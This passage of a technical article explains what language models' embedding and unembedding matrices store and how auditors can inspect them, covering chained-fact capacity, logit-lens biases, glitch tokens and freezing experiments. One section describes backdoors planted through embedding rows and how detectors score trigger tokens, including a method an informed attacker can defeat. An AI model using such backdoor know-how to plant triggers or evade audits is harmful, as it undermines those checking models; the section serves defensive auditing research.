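|---|---|---|---|
| Every MLP stores all the one-hop facts | 3 | 20 | 16,384 per layer |
| The subject's row stores all 64 final answers | 3 | 774 | 768, then 192, then 48 |
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | 70 | 48 |

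In the first design, each MLP has one neuron for every pair of subject and relation, so its width is of order $NR$. The embedding rows are short because they only have to identify the subject. In the second design, the embedding dimension is of order $R^k \log N$ for $k$ hops. With four relations and three hops, each layer reads one relation from the question and discards three quarters of the remaining answers, going from 64 to 16 to 4 to 1. With chain-of-thought, the row only needs the four one-hop answers, and the same small layer runs again for each hop. The dimension is then of order $R \log N + k$, where the $k$ term is for tracking positions.

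They also proved that without chain-of-thought some of this cost is unavoidable. Suppose that the relations are arbitrary one-to-one pairings. The proof counts how many different sets of $k$-hop answers are possible and requires the model to have enough bits to tell them apart. If the layers have $W$ bits in total and each row has $D$, then

$$W \ge (R-1)\,N \log_2(N/e) - ND - RD.$$

In the worked example, the first term is about 31.7 bits per subject. If each row held only 12 bits, enough to identify the subject, the layers would have to store at least 80,000 bits.

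Another bound in the same theorem covers the whole tree of final answers, but it applies only when there are many more subjects than $R^{2k}$. In the worked case $R^{2k}$ is itself 4,096, so the bound doesn't apply. One design therefore uses 768 bits, but the theorem doesn't prove that a model of this size without chain-of-thought needs either rows that large or correspondingly large layers.

An auditor can still use the growth with $k$ to rule out some explanations. The 768 bits would fit in a row of the largest GPT-2's embedding table at 2 bits per number. With 16 relations instead of four, three hops give 4,096 possible chains, whose answers need 49,152 bits. The row holds only 25,600 bits at 16 bits per number, so it could not store independent answers for every chain. If a model of that size answered all such questions without writing intermediate steps, its layers would have to do some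 of the computation, unless the facts had enough structure to compress.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested chained questions on one-layer models with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions. With chain-of-thought and learned embeddings, accuracy was nearly perfect even for four hops and 16 relations. Without chain-of-thought, it fell sharply as hops and relations increased. With frozen embeddings, the models failed in nearly all cases, even with chain-of-thought. The failures without chain-of-thought could come from too few layers as well as from embedding rows that are too small, because the theoretical designs for that case use one layer per hop and the trained models had only one layer.

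The chain-of-thought result affects how to interpret a common test, in which an experimenter deletes the intermediate steps from a model's written reasoning and checks whether the model still gets the answer right. If it doesn't, the model used those steps, but it may have used each one only as the key for another table lookup.

### Embeddings that make the chain unnecessary

The estimate of $R^k$ answers per row assumes the facts are random. When they have structure, a much smaller entry can replace the chain. Basareh and colleagues found that models needed fewer dimensions when one relation was always the combination of two others, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent". Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) give the most striking example in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*.

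The experiments used path-star graphs, in which thousands of separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node. The model learned the connections during training, from pairs of neighbouring nodes in both directions, and never saw the graph in a prompt. Given the last node of a path, it had to produce the whole path from the centre outwards. The first step is the difficult one, because the model has to choose among up to 10,000 branches before it has written anything that would help.

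The experimenters trained the model to find three quarters of the paths and tested it on the rest, for which it had seen only the individual connections. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, it chose the correct first step far more often than chance, and on some graphs every time. This held even when they trained it to predict only the first step.

If the model had stored the connections as an ordinary lookup table, this should have been very hard to learn. In such a table the embedding rows are arbitrary labels, and a matrix in the layers records which nodes are neighbours:

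$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v), \qquad W = \sum_{(a,b)\ \text{connected}} \Phi(a)\,\Phi(b)^\top,$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the row for node $u$. To get from the end of a path to its first step, the layers would have to look up the previous node, then the one before that, and so on along the path. A network can represent such a chain, but training has trouble finding it. A chain with one wrong link gives an answer no better than a guess, so the training signal doesn't reveal that the other links are right. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the search should take time exponential in the length of the path. They don't have a proof for this task, but when they froze the embeddings, the same transformer still failed after 50,000 passes through the training data.

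With learned embeddings, the model avoids the chain because the rows for a path's first and last nodes point in similar directions. In the simplest version, the score is $\Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v)$, and the model picks the neighbour of the centre whose row scores highest against the row it was given. A row needs only about 13 bits to indicate one of 10,000 paths, however long the path is.

An auditor might search a model's training data to check whether the model could have memorised an answer. The search would find nothing here, because the first and last nodes of a test path never occurred together in training. The auditor might then conclude that the layers computed the answer when the model ran, although training had already done most of the computation and stored the result in the embedding matrix.

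Noroozizadeh and colleagues can partly explain how connections between neighbours produce rows that reflect distant relations. Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for every connected pair of nodes. The entries of $A^\ell$ count the routes of $\ell$ steps between nodes. In terms of the eigenvectors $e_i$ of $A$ and their eigenvalues $\lambda_i$,

$$A^\ell = \sum_i \lambda_i^\ell\, e_i e_i^\top,$$

so the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues dominate as $\ell$ grows. Rows built from those few eigenvectors therefore describe which nodes are close over many steps. In a model with only an embedding matrix, which also served as its unembedding, the rows settled on roughly these directions, even when they were wide enough to store much more.

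Deeper models also organise their rows this way, even though they could use a lookup table instead, and the reason is unknown. Noroozizadeh and colleagues test and reject several obvious explanations. The pattern appears even if the model trains only on neighbouring pairs, so the path-finding task doesn't cause it. Small networks with frozen embeddings can memorise the same connections, so the lookup table isn't too large for them. In wide versions of these networks, training reaches the lookup table in two steps but takes about a hundred or more to reach the organised rows. For a path-star graph, the organised rows take no fewer bits than the lookup table.

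The pattern is also far from universal. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained small transformers to memorise graphs of 60 nodes and compared the distances between the nodes' final-layer vectors with the distances in the graph. All the models memorised their graphs almost perfectly, but the rank correlation between the two kinds of distance was only 0.04 for a simple chain of nodes, compared with 0.63 for a ring with random shortcuts. A one-way ring also scored 0.04, but this means less, because the graph distance is 1 from a node to the next and 59 back, while the distance between two vectors is the same both ways. Reddy and colleagues report that two-way connections did not change their overall conclusion.

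The two groups trained their models differently and measured different things, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Noroozizadeh and colleagues looked mainly at the embedding rows, and found that their organisation depended heavily on training settings. On a ring of 15 nodes, one combination of large initial values and a low learning rate produced pure lookup storage, and raising the learning rate brought the organised rows back. A model can therefore recall individual facts perfectly with either kind of table, so an auditor can't tell from that recall alone whether the rows also contain the answers to longer chains.

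## Inspecting the embedding and unembedding matrices directly

An auditor with access to a model's weights can read its embedding and unembedding matrices directly. Each row corresponds to a known token, which makes these matrices easier to interpret than the weights between them. Most of the checks below don't require running the model.

### The direct path as a table of token pairs

In the direct path's table, $W_U W_E$, each entry is the dot product of the current token's embedding row with a possible next token's unembedding row. Suppose that rows have only two numbers. The embedding rows are (3, 0) for "Barack", (0, 3) for "Hong" and (−1, −1) for "the". The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "Obama", (0, 1) for "Kong" and (−1, −1) for "house". The scores are then:

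| Current token | "Obama" | "Kong" | "house" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barack" | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| "Hong" | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| "the" | −1 | −1 | 2 |

If the model had no layers, the softmax would turn the scores after "Barack" into about 95% for "Obama", 5% for "Kong" and 0.2% for "house".

The training loss of a model without layers is lowest when the probability of each next token $t$ after the current token $s$ equals $p(t \mid s)$, the share of the time that $t$ follows $s$ in the training text. The softmax makes probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the ideal scores are

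$$w_t \cdot e_s = \log p(t \mid s) + c_s,$$

where $e_s$ is the embedding row of $s$, $w_t$ is the unembedding row of $t$, and $c_s$ is a constant that the softmax cancels. A real model can only approximate this. GPT-2's table has about 2.5 billion entries, and even the largest version has to produce them from rows of 1,600 numbers.

In a model with layers, a low score for a familiar pair is weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the pair, because the layers may predict it. The embedding may also store information in dimensions the unembedding doesn't read. Elhage and colleagues found that each matrix uses a fairly small part of the residual stream's dimensions, and that some of those dimensions are used by only one matrix.

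High scores are more useful to an auditor. If the right answer to a question is near the top of the table row for the question's last token, the model may be biased towards that answer regardless of the rest of the question.

### Normalisation and shared matrices

Before the unembedding, most models divide the final vector by the typical size of its coordinates, then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. The gain is the same for every input, so an auditor can multiply it into the unembedding before inspecting the matrix. Leaving out the gain can change which tokens rank highest.

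The divisor is harder to handle because it depends on everything the layers have added. If it is 6 for some prompt, the direct path's scores after "Barack" shrink to 0.5, 0 and −0.5. On those scores alone, "Obama" would be 1.6 times as likely as "Kong", down from 20 times. Dar and colleagues ignore normalisation when they read weights as tokens because, they say, it changes a vector's magnitude and not its direction. That is reasonable for the ranking within a row, but the sizes of the scores don't show how much the direct path matters in a real prompt.

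When the same matrix embeds and unembeds tokens, the table's score for a token following itself is the squared length of that token's row. This is usually large, so the direct path favours repeating the current token. The table is also symmetric, apart from the divisor and any position vectors, so "Obama" after "Barack" gets the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", although only the first is common in text. The layers have to correct both errors, so the table is a poor guide to what such a model predicts.

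Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared matrix for embedding and unembedding and one with separate matrices. In the version with separate matrices, a token's two rows were almost perpendicular on average, with a cosine similarity of 0.012 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). After fitting the best linear map from each separate matrix to the shared one, they found that the shared matrix resembled the unembedding (0.719) more than the embedding (0.525). The two versions were trained on somewhat different data, but a comparison of two larger models gave the same ordering.

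This is probably because the output role dominates early training. In the first 1,000 steps, about 70% of the training signal reaching the shared matrix came from the output side. An auditor who finds structure in a shared matrix therefore shouldn't assume that the layers use it as input.

GPT-2 and Gemma use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use separate ones. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters share one matrix, and those with 8 billion or more have two. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2 among the small models that share one.

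### What the unembedding adds by itself

The unembedding also stores information that doesn't depend on the current token. When the context gives little guidance, a sensible fallback is to predict each token about as often as it occurs in text generally. The unembedding can support this if its rows have a part that grows with the logarithm of the token's frequency $f_t$:

$$w_t = (\log f_t)\,c + r_t.$$

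Here $c$ is a direction shared by all rows and $r_t$ is the rest of row $t$. Any vector with a positive component along $c$ raises the scores of frequent tokens, regardless of its other components.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that use token frequencies. They studied Pythia 410M because its training text is public, so they could count how often each token occurs. The less confident the model was, the closer its output came to those frequencies. The researchers then replaced the output of single neurons in the last layer with its average. For some neurons, much of the effect of this replacement disappeared when they prevented the token scores from shifting in line with log frequency.

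One of these neurons lowers the scores of common tokens, yet it brings the model's output closer to how often tokens occur overall. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that without this neuron, the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

The unembedding also barely responds to some directions in its input. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and measures how strongly the matrix amplifies each one. In GPT-2 small, amplification is close to zero for about a dozen of the unembedding's 768 directions. Some neurons in the last layer have large output weights that point almost entirely along these directions. They hardly change any score directly, but they make the final vector longer, so the normalisation divides everything else by a larger number.

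The example above shows the effect if we add a third coordinate to every vector and set it to zero in every unembedding row. The normalisation divides the final vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. With a final vector of (3, 0, 0), the scores after "Barack" are 1.73, 0 and −1.73, and "Obama" gets 83%. If a neuron adds 4 to the third coordinate, the scores become 1.04, 0 and −1.04, which lowers "Obama" to 68% without changing the ranking.

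To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues removed the variation in a neuron's output twice, once with the divisor free to change and once with it fixed. For six such neurons in GPT-2 small, fixing the divisor removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. It made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The clearest case came from repeated text, where models tend to be very sure of the next token. In that setting, limiting one neuron to its earlier average cut the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, by up to 70%. The researchers found similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Gemma.

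An auditor who judges neurons only by the tokens they promote would dismiss as unimportant those that write to directions the unembedding matrix does not read. The auditor can measure how much of a neuron's output lies in these directions using only the weights.

The directions that the unembedding amplifies most are also easy to list but can be hard to interpret. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) lists the tokens that score highest along each of the 30 strongest directions in three models. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the strongest direction favours punctuation and short function words. In Gemma-2-2B, it favours words spelled with the long s (ſ) of old printed books. Miyashita takes this as a sign that Google trained Gemma on a large amount of historical text.

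A strong direction for tokens with the long s could at least as plausibly come from a lack of training data as from plenty of it. Earlier Gemma models hardly saw these tokens in training, and the unembedding rows of such tokens tend to point the same way. A strong direction also doesn't show that the layers ever produce a vector that points along it.

### What the logit lens inherits

Everything stored in the unembedding's rows affects what the logit lens shows. With the split into frequency and remainder above, and leaving normalisation aside, the lens at layer $\ell$ gives token $t$ the score

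$$w_t \cdot h_\ell = (\log f_t)(c \cdot h_\ell) + r_t \cdot h_\ell.$$

Suppose an auditor wants to know when a model starts to favour "Canberra" over "Paris", and "Paris" is 20 times as common in the training text. If $c \cdot h_\ell$ is 1, "Paris" starts with an advantage of $\log 20 \approx 3$. The lens may therefore show "Paris" in the early layers even if nothing there favours it as an answer. The later switch to "Canberra" may then look like a correction.

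A simple control is to apply the lens to the average vector from many unrelated prompts at the same layer. If "Paris" scores as high there, the reading depends little on the question. This control won't reveal answers that the unembedding stores for particular tokens, as in the toy network whose whole table is there.

The lens also misses anything in directions that have little weight in the unembedding, apart from its effect on the divisor. With a shared matrix, its first readings are also biased towards the input token. A tuned lens can correct some of this, but Lopardo and colleagues found that early layers remained harder to read in the shared version of OLMo-1B. At the input, the distance between the tuned lens's predicted distribution and the model's final one was about 9.2 bits, compared with 7.0 in the version with separate matrices. An auditor who compares two models layer by layer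 could mistake this difference in readability for a difference in when the models compute their answers.

### Rows that training hardly touched

The simplest check on a single row is its norm, or length. Norms vary with token frequency, so a row's norm is unusual only if it differs from those of similarly frequent tokens. Lopardo and colleagues plotted norm against frequency for OLMo-1B early in training. Unembedding rows were longer for more frequent tokens, up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, and then somewhat shorter for the most frequent ones. The rows of the separate embedding matrix had barely changed from their initial lengths.

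Very short embedding rows often belong to tokens that the model rarely or never saw in training. Such tokens exist because developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, from different data than the model's training text. For example, a username that appears often in one forum archive can become a token but never appear in the training text. People call these glitch tokens because they can cause strange or garbled output.

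Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed the standard way to find tokens that never occur in training. In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, training doesn't adjust an unused token's embedding row, except through weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero. The row therefore stays at its small starting length or gets shorter, so the token can be identified by its row's small norm. This doesn't work when the embedding and unembedding share a matrix, because every training step adjusts all the output rows. Training pushes the rows of unused tokens in a similar direction, so that these tokens get very low scores. Land and Bartolo therefore average the rows of some tokens known to be unused and look for other rows that point the same way.

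They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens by prompting the model to repeat each one. They confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. Their counts include:

| Model | Shared matrix | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | yes | 999 | 67 |
| Pythia 6.7B | no | 993 | 14 |
| Llama 2 7B | no | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | no | 2,540 | 556 |
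| Gemma 2B | yes | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | no | 2,966 | 2,450 |

The confirmed tokens usually made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Pythia has few of them, probably because its developers built the tokenizer from the same text they trained the model on.

Checking the rows alone is only a filter. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompt test on all 49,575 eligible tokens for a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, and 191 failed. The filter, which selected the most suspicious 2% of tokens, caught 175 of these and missed 16. It also selected 818 tokens that the model could repeat, though some of these may still cause trouble because the test's criterion for failure was strict.

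The filter also depends on how developers applied weight decay. In Pythia, weight decay affects only the rows in use, so the rows of unseen tokens are short but not close to zero. An early OLMo model had no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use its output rows instead.

More recent work offers other ways to find and repair glitch tokens. Miyashita's score, which uses only the unembedding, picked out a well-known Chinese glitch token in GPT-OSS-120B. GlitchMiner, presented at AAAI in January 2026, uses gradients to search for glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs them without retraining the model, by splitting the affected text into different tokens.

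An embedding row that training never adjusted can help an auditor work out where an answer comes from. If the model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, that row can't contain a learned answer, so a probe that succeeds on it at layer 0 must be using something else, such as the row's random starting values.

Nearly identical rows can be a sign of stored answers. In the toy network that stores its answers in the embedding, two tokens with the same answer have the same row. In real models, rows may be similar for more ordinary reasons, such as both tokens being under-trained or being spellings of the same word, like "invalid" with and without a capital letter. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports that tokens cluster by how they are written, whether the embedding and unembedding matrices are shared or separate. An auditor should rule out these causes before treating similar rows as evidence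 of a common answer.

### Comparing rows before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. If the original model is available, an auditor can subtract its rows from the fine-tuned model's rows to see which tokens' rows changed most. This comparison matters for security because attackers have planted harmful behaviour in language models by changing individual embedding rows. Such behaviour is called a backdoor if it appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger.

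The size of the change is misleading by itself, because the rows of common words move more in any fine-tuning. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, correct for this by dividing each row's change by the logarithm of the word's frequency in ordinary text:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\lVert e_i^{\text{after}} - e_i^{\text{before}} \rVert}{\log \max(f_i, 20)}.$$

A normally rare word that appears often in the fine-tuning data should then stand out. In one backdoored version of BERT, an older Google language model, the trigger word scored 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1.

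The separation is much less clear when the backdoor isn't mainly in the trigger word's row. Zhang and colleagues reset the 200 highest-scoring rows to their original values, alongside another defence that had no effect by itself. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to about 11% on average in three attacks that acted directly on the trigger word's row, but stayed at 100% in four others. Either those four backdoors worked without the changed rows, or the reset missed the rows that mattered.

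When Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, fine-tuned only BERT's embedding matrix on poisoned data, the rows of trigger tokens moved about 0.1 further than other rows. When they fine-tuned all the weights, as is more usual, the difference was only about 0.01. Their defence therefore retrains the embedding matrix separately, which requires the training data. An auditor who has only the finished model has to look for the smaller difference.

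It also flags many tokens that aren't part of a trigger. Each of its three rounds marks the 5% of rows that moved most, or about 1,500 of BERT's 30,522, although a trigger usually has only a few tokens. For a backdoor triggered by sentence structure, the attack still succeeded 38% of the time after marking 3% of rows, and 16% of the time after marking 10%. But marking 10% also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by about 1 percentage point, and by 3.5 points in a test with a different kind of trigger.

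Ordinary fine-tuning can also change some rows much more than others. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) point out in *DKL* that formatting tokens such as Mistral's "[INST]", which marks an instruction, differ strongly between a base model and its chat version. These tokens are rare in ordinary text but appear in nearly every chat example, so a score that divides by log frequency would make them look especially suspicious. The overall amount of change also varies between models. Miyashita found almost no difference between the unembeddings of the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, but substantial differences in Qwen2.5-1.5B. An auditor therefore needs harmless fine-tuned versions of the same base model for comparison.

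If fine-tuning left the embedding matrix frozen, every row's change is zero, so comparing the rows before and after reveals nothing. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a check for this case. It measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token, then compares the result with about five clean fine-tuned models. This comparison is essential because the raw token rankings of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the raw measurement detects is a property of the base model.

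For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. A related test for whether a model has a backdoor at all raised two false alarms on six clean models, and none after Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the changes. Six models are too few to say much about the false-alarm rate, because a test that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of the six about a quarter of the time. Khilar also shows that an attacker who knows about the method can defeat it.

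*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested many more clean models. Its method uses the unembedding to turn weight changes into tokens, as Dar and colleagues did when they recovered words about film reviews from a model fine-tuned on them. A script feeds a token's embedding row to the last MLP of both the original model and the fine-tuned one, then scores the difference between the two outputs against every unembedding row. One backdoored model changed web addresses ending in "test" to end in "invalid". In that model, the token "test" produced a large increase in the score for "invalid", which did not happen in any of 22 clean models. A language model reads a page of such results and decides whether to flag the fine-tuned model.

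It flagged 40 of 47 models with this backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. Even at that rate, about seven in ten flags would be false if only one model in 100 had a backdoor. The method missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of an address and all 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and add small matrices alongside them. Bulut compared this with a low-compute test that runs both models on six example tasks and lists the tokens that the fine-tuned one makes more likely. The same language model used that list to flag 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters.

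## Freezing and replacing embeddings to see what they contribute

Someone who controls a model's training can find out where else the model could have stored what it learned, which the finished weights don't show. They freeze some parts of the network at their random starting values, train the rest, and check which abilities the model still learns. The frozen values were set before training began, so they can't contain anything from the training data, and whatever the model learned must be in the parts that changed.

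### Training only the tables

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the attention and MLP weights of two-layer transformers and trained only the embedding matrix, the position vectors and the unembedding matrix. In their model for modular addition, with 1,024-dimensional vectors, about 204,000 of the 25.4 million parameters (0.8%) were trainable.

They used four tasks. The model had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199, find the value paired with a given marker in a list of up to 30 pairs, add two ten-digit numbers written with their digits reversed, or decide whether a string of up to 60 brackets was balanced. The table gives the median accuracy on test examples over ten runs:

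| Task | Embedding and unembedding trained | Embedding only | Unembedding only | Embedding and unembedding, width 16 | Everything trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval from a list | 100% | 100% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 100% | 27.3% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Bracket matching | 100% | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

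The first three columns are for width 1,024, and "embedding" includes the position vectors. When Zhong and Andreas also froze the position vectors but trained both matrices, accuracy on decimal addition fell to 48.5%. Accuracy on the other three tasks stayed at 98.5% or higher.

Modular addition needed both the embedding and the unembedding to be trained. Models with only one of them trained memorised many sums without learning to add. With only the embedding trained, the model got 68.3% of its training sums right but almost none of the test sums. With only the unembedding trained, it got 47.9% of the training sums right and did no better than guessing on the test sums.

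Zhong and Andreas also trained transformers in which attention sums everything up to the current position, so the model can't choose which positions to read. These models reached 17.7% on retrieval and 26.4% on decimal addition, about the same as transformers with only the unembedding trained. They also reached 97.3% on bracket matching, which makes the bracket results weak evidence about attention.

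Freezing is the main reason modular addition fails at width 16, since full training still reaches 97.2% at that width. Retrieval fails there even with full training, so freezing isn't the main problem for that task.

### How embeddings can steer random layers

An attention head decides how strongly position $i$ should read from position $j$ with a score that, apart from scaling, is

$$h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, h_j.$$

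The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are random and fixed, but in the first layer the vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ come from the embedding rows and position vectors. Training can therefore adjust the rows so that the fixed formula gives the right pairs a high score. In the retrieval model, each value attended to its marker in the first layer, and the marker at the end attended to the matching value in the second layer. Fully trained models solve such tasks with a similar two-step pattern, called an induction head.

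A rough count suggests why width matters. Suppose a task needs only $k$ of the model's $d$ dimensions. Choosing $k$ directions involves $kd$ numbers, and making one random matrix behave as required within those directions imposes about $k^2$ conditions. For $k = 10$, a model of width 1,024 has 10,240 numbers to choose and about 100 conditions per matrix. A model of width 16 has only 160 numbers to choose, while the several matrices in its layers together impose several hundred conditions.

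Zhong and Andreas call this explanation subspace selection, meaning that the embeddings confine the model's activity to a few directions in which the random layers already do something close to the task. They found that after the first layer of the modular addition model, the ten strongest directions accounted for 63.6% of the variation in the internal vectors, compared with 21.5% in a fully trained model. The ten most variable individual neurons accounted for only 3.3%, so the useful directions were spread over many neurons and could not have been isolated by pruning the network down to a few.

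The measurement doesn't separate the two kinds of model on every task. For retrieval, the share was 30.0% with random layers and 83.5% with trained ones. In a more direct test, random transformers had to imitate the outputs of other, smaller random transformers. Their error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 32, even though the imitators were much wider. This fits the idea that embeddings can bring out only computations that need few dimensions.

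Models with random layers can also become less accurate as they get deeper. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) repeated the decimal addition experiment with more layers. Accuracy fell from 100% with two random layers to 23.5% with eight and 22.9% with 16. They attribute the drop to rank collapse, in which the vectors of different tokens become more alike as they pass through random layers, until they are too similar to distinguish. In language models with random layers, the covariance between different tokens' final vectors rose from 0.002 at two layers to 0.054 at 32. A design with specially scaled random attention kept 100% accuracy at 16 layers, but it also had trained MLPs, so the comparison doesn't show which change prevented the drop.

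### Learned in the tables, computed in the layers

As with exclusive-or, adding up table entries can't solve modular addition. Suppose that each possible answer $c$ had the score $f_c(a) + g_c(b)$. There are 199 pairs $(a, b)$ whose correct answer is $c$, and across them $a$ takes every value once, as does $b$. If the model is always right, $c$ must outscore any other answer $c'$ on each of these pairs. Adding up the 199 inequalities gives

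$$\sum_a f_c(a) + \sum_b g_c(b) \;>\; \sum_a f_{c'}(a) + \sum_b g_{c'}(b).$$

The pairs whose correct answer is $c'$ give the reverse inequality, which is a contradiction. The random layers must therefore combine the two numbers.

The layers compute the sum when the model runs, so removing them would destroy its ability to add. This would show that the model depends on the layers, but not that training taught them to add, since their weights are the same as before training. Everything the model learned is in the embedding and unembedding matrices, which translate the problem into a form that suits these particular random weights. The same matrices would be useless with different random weights.

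Zhong and Andreas warn that if random matrices can perform structured tasks when given the right inputs, inspecting a model's weight matrices without those inputs may reveal little about what the model does.

A theoretical result takes this further, to a network in which even the embedding and the output layer are random. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, studied a single attention layer whose user may only place extra vectors in front of the input. They proved that suitable vectors almost always exist for approximating any function that meets a standard smoothness condition. Their construction starts from $n$ example points $x_i$ with known values $y_i$. It solves linear equations for $n$ vectors that make the fixed attention layer output approximately

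$$\frac{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}},$$

where $x$ is the input and $h$ sets how quickly the influence of an example fades with distance. This is an average of the stored values that favours the examples closest to $x$. The added vectors are in effect a lookup table of examples, and the random layer finds the nearest entries and interpolates between them. More accurate answers need more entries.

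### What the tables failed to store

Random layers are much less useful when there is no pattern to exploit. Zhong and Andreas gave each of 262,144 pairs of numbers an arbitrary answer from 512 possibilities, which takes 9 bits per pair to store. They trained two-layer models of width 128 to memorise the answers:

| Model | Pairs memorised | Trained parameters | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
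| Everything trained | 80.5% | 659,584 | 2.88 |
| Only embedding and unembedding trained | 4.5% | 262,784 | 0.41 |

Part of the accuracy gap comes from the models' difference in size. To hold every answer, the second model would have needed to store about 9 bits per trained parameter, far more than such models usually do. But the difference is still sevenfold after adjusting for size, as the last column shows.

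The 0.41 bits per parameter is also well below the roughly 2 that Basareh and colleagues measured, but their models had trained layers. Here every number appears in 512 pairs, so its row has to help produce 512 unrelated answers, and the layers can't learn to separate them. At least when the layers are random, the memorisation result is poor support for Zhong and Andreas's conclusion that input embeddings can hold much of a model's knowledge.

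Dong and colleagues used the same kind of task to compare other parts of the network. With everything trained, their model stored 2.98 bits per trained parameter. Freezing the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights, reduced this to 2.25, and freezing the MLPs reduced it to 1.13. The embeddings were trainable in all three cases, but they made up for little of what the MLPs would have stored if trained.

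Ordinary language needs both patterns and memorised facts. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, Zhong and Andreas's model with random layers reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training. This is equivalent to choosing among 14 equally likely tokens instead of about four. The model had width 512 and about 10 million trained parameters, but it performed only about as well as a fully trained model with width 32 and 0.7 million parameters. Increasing the number of random layers from two to four made the loss worse. The random-layer model's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but they made little sense. In one, Max's tower falls down, and then "Max fell down and hurt his knee".

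### Training everything except the embeddings

The opposite experiment freezes the embedding matrix and trains the layers. The rows can be random, as in the frozen-embedding tests of factual recall, or they can come from a fixed rule. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) rendered each token's characters as a small black-and-white image, compressed the image to 1,024 numbers, and scaled the result to a standard length to make the token's row. The rows clustered by the length of the token rather than its meaning.

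Language models with up to 0.5 billion parameters learned from these inputs, and one had almost the same loss curve as a matching model with trainable embeddings. The frozen-embedding models must therefore have learned what words mean somewhere after the input. Images of random noise also worked, but training was five to ten times slower. Pictures of words may help because words with a common stem look alike, so the frozen rows contain some useful information.

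Bochkov also claims that frozen embeddings improve reasoning, because a trainable embedding has to represent both the form and the meaning of a token. The main evidence is that the model with frozen embeddings scored 22.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the one with trainable embeddings scored 11.4%. But each question has four options, so neither model beat the 25% expected from guessing. A score as low as 11.4% is more likely to come from a problem with the answer format than from weaker reasoning.

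Later experiments removed the pictures as well. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, Bochkov (2026) numbered the tokens from 0 to 65,535 and used each number's 16 binary digits, repeated 64 times to fill the vector, as its embedding. Token 5 became 1010000000000000, with the smallest digit first. Over three runs each, models with these codes had an average perplexity of 2.36 on held-out text, compared with 2.44 for models with a trainable table, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely choices that would give the same uncertainty.) On MMLU, both kinds of model now scored close to 25%.

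A trainable table did help in larger models. In a follow-up, *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) trained five models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The model with a trainable table predicted the last word of a passage correctly 47.7% of the time, while the four with fixed codes scored between 42.3% and 44.5%. It also scored higher on most of the other tests where results were clearly above chance. Adding a layer to one of the fixed-code models, which restored about two thirds of the missing parameters, did not close the gap. Each model was trained only once, so small differences between the four codes mean little.

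In both studies of binary codes, the unembedding remained trainable and separate from the input embedding. It had about 100 million parameters in the larger models, so it could have stored some of the information that the embedding matrix would normally hold. The experiments show that a model can work without learned meaning in its input table, but they don't show that the attention and MLP layers hold all of that meaning.

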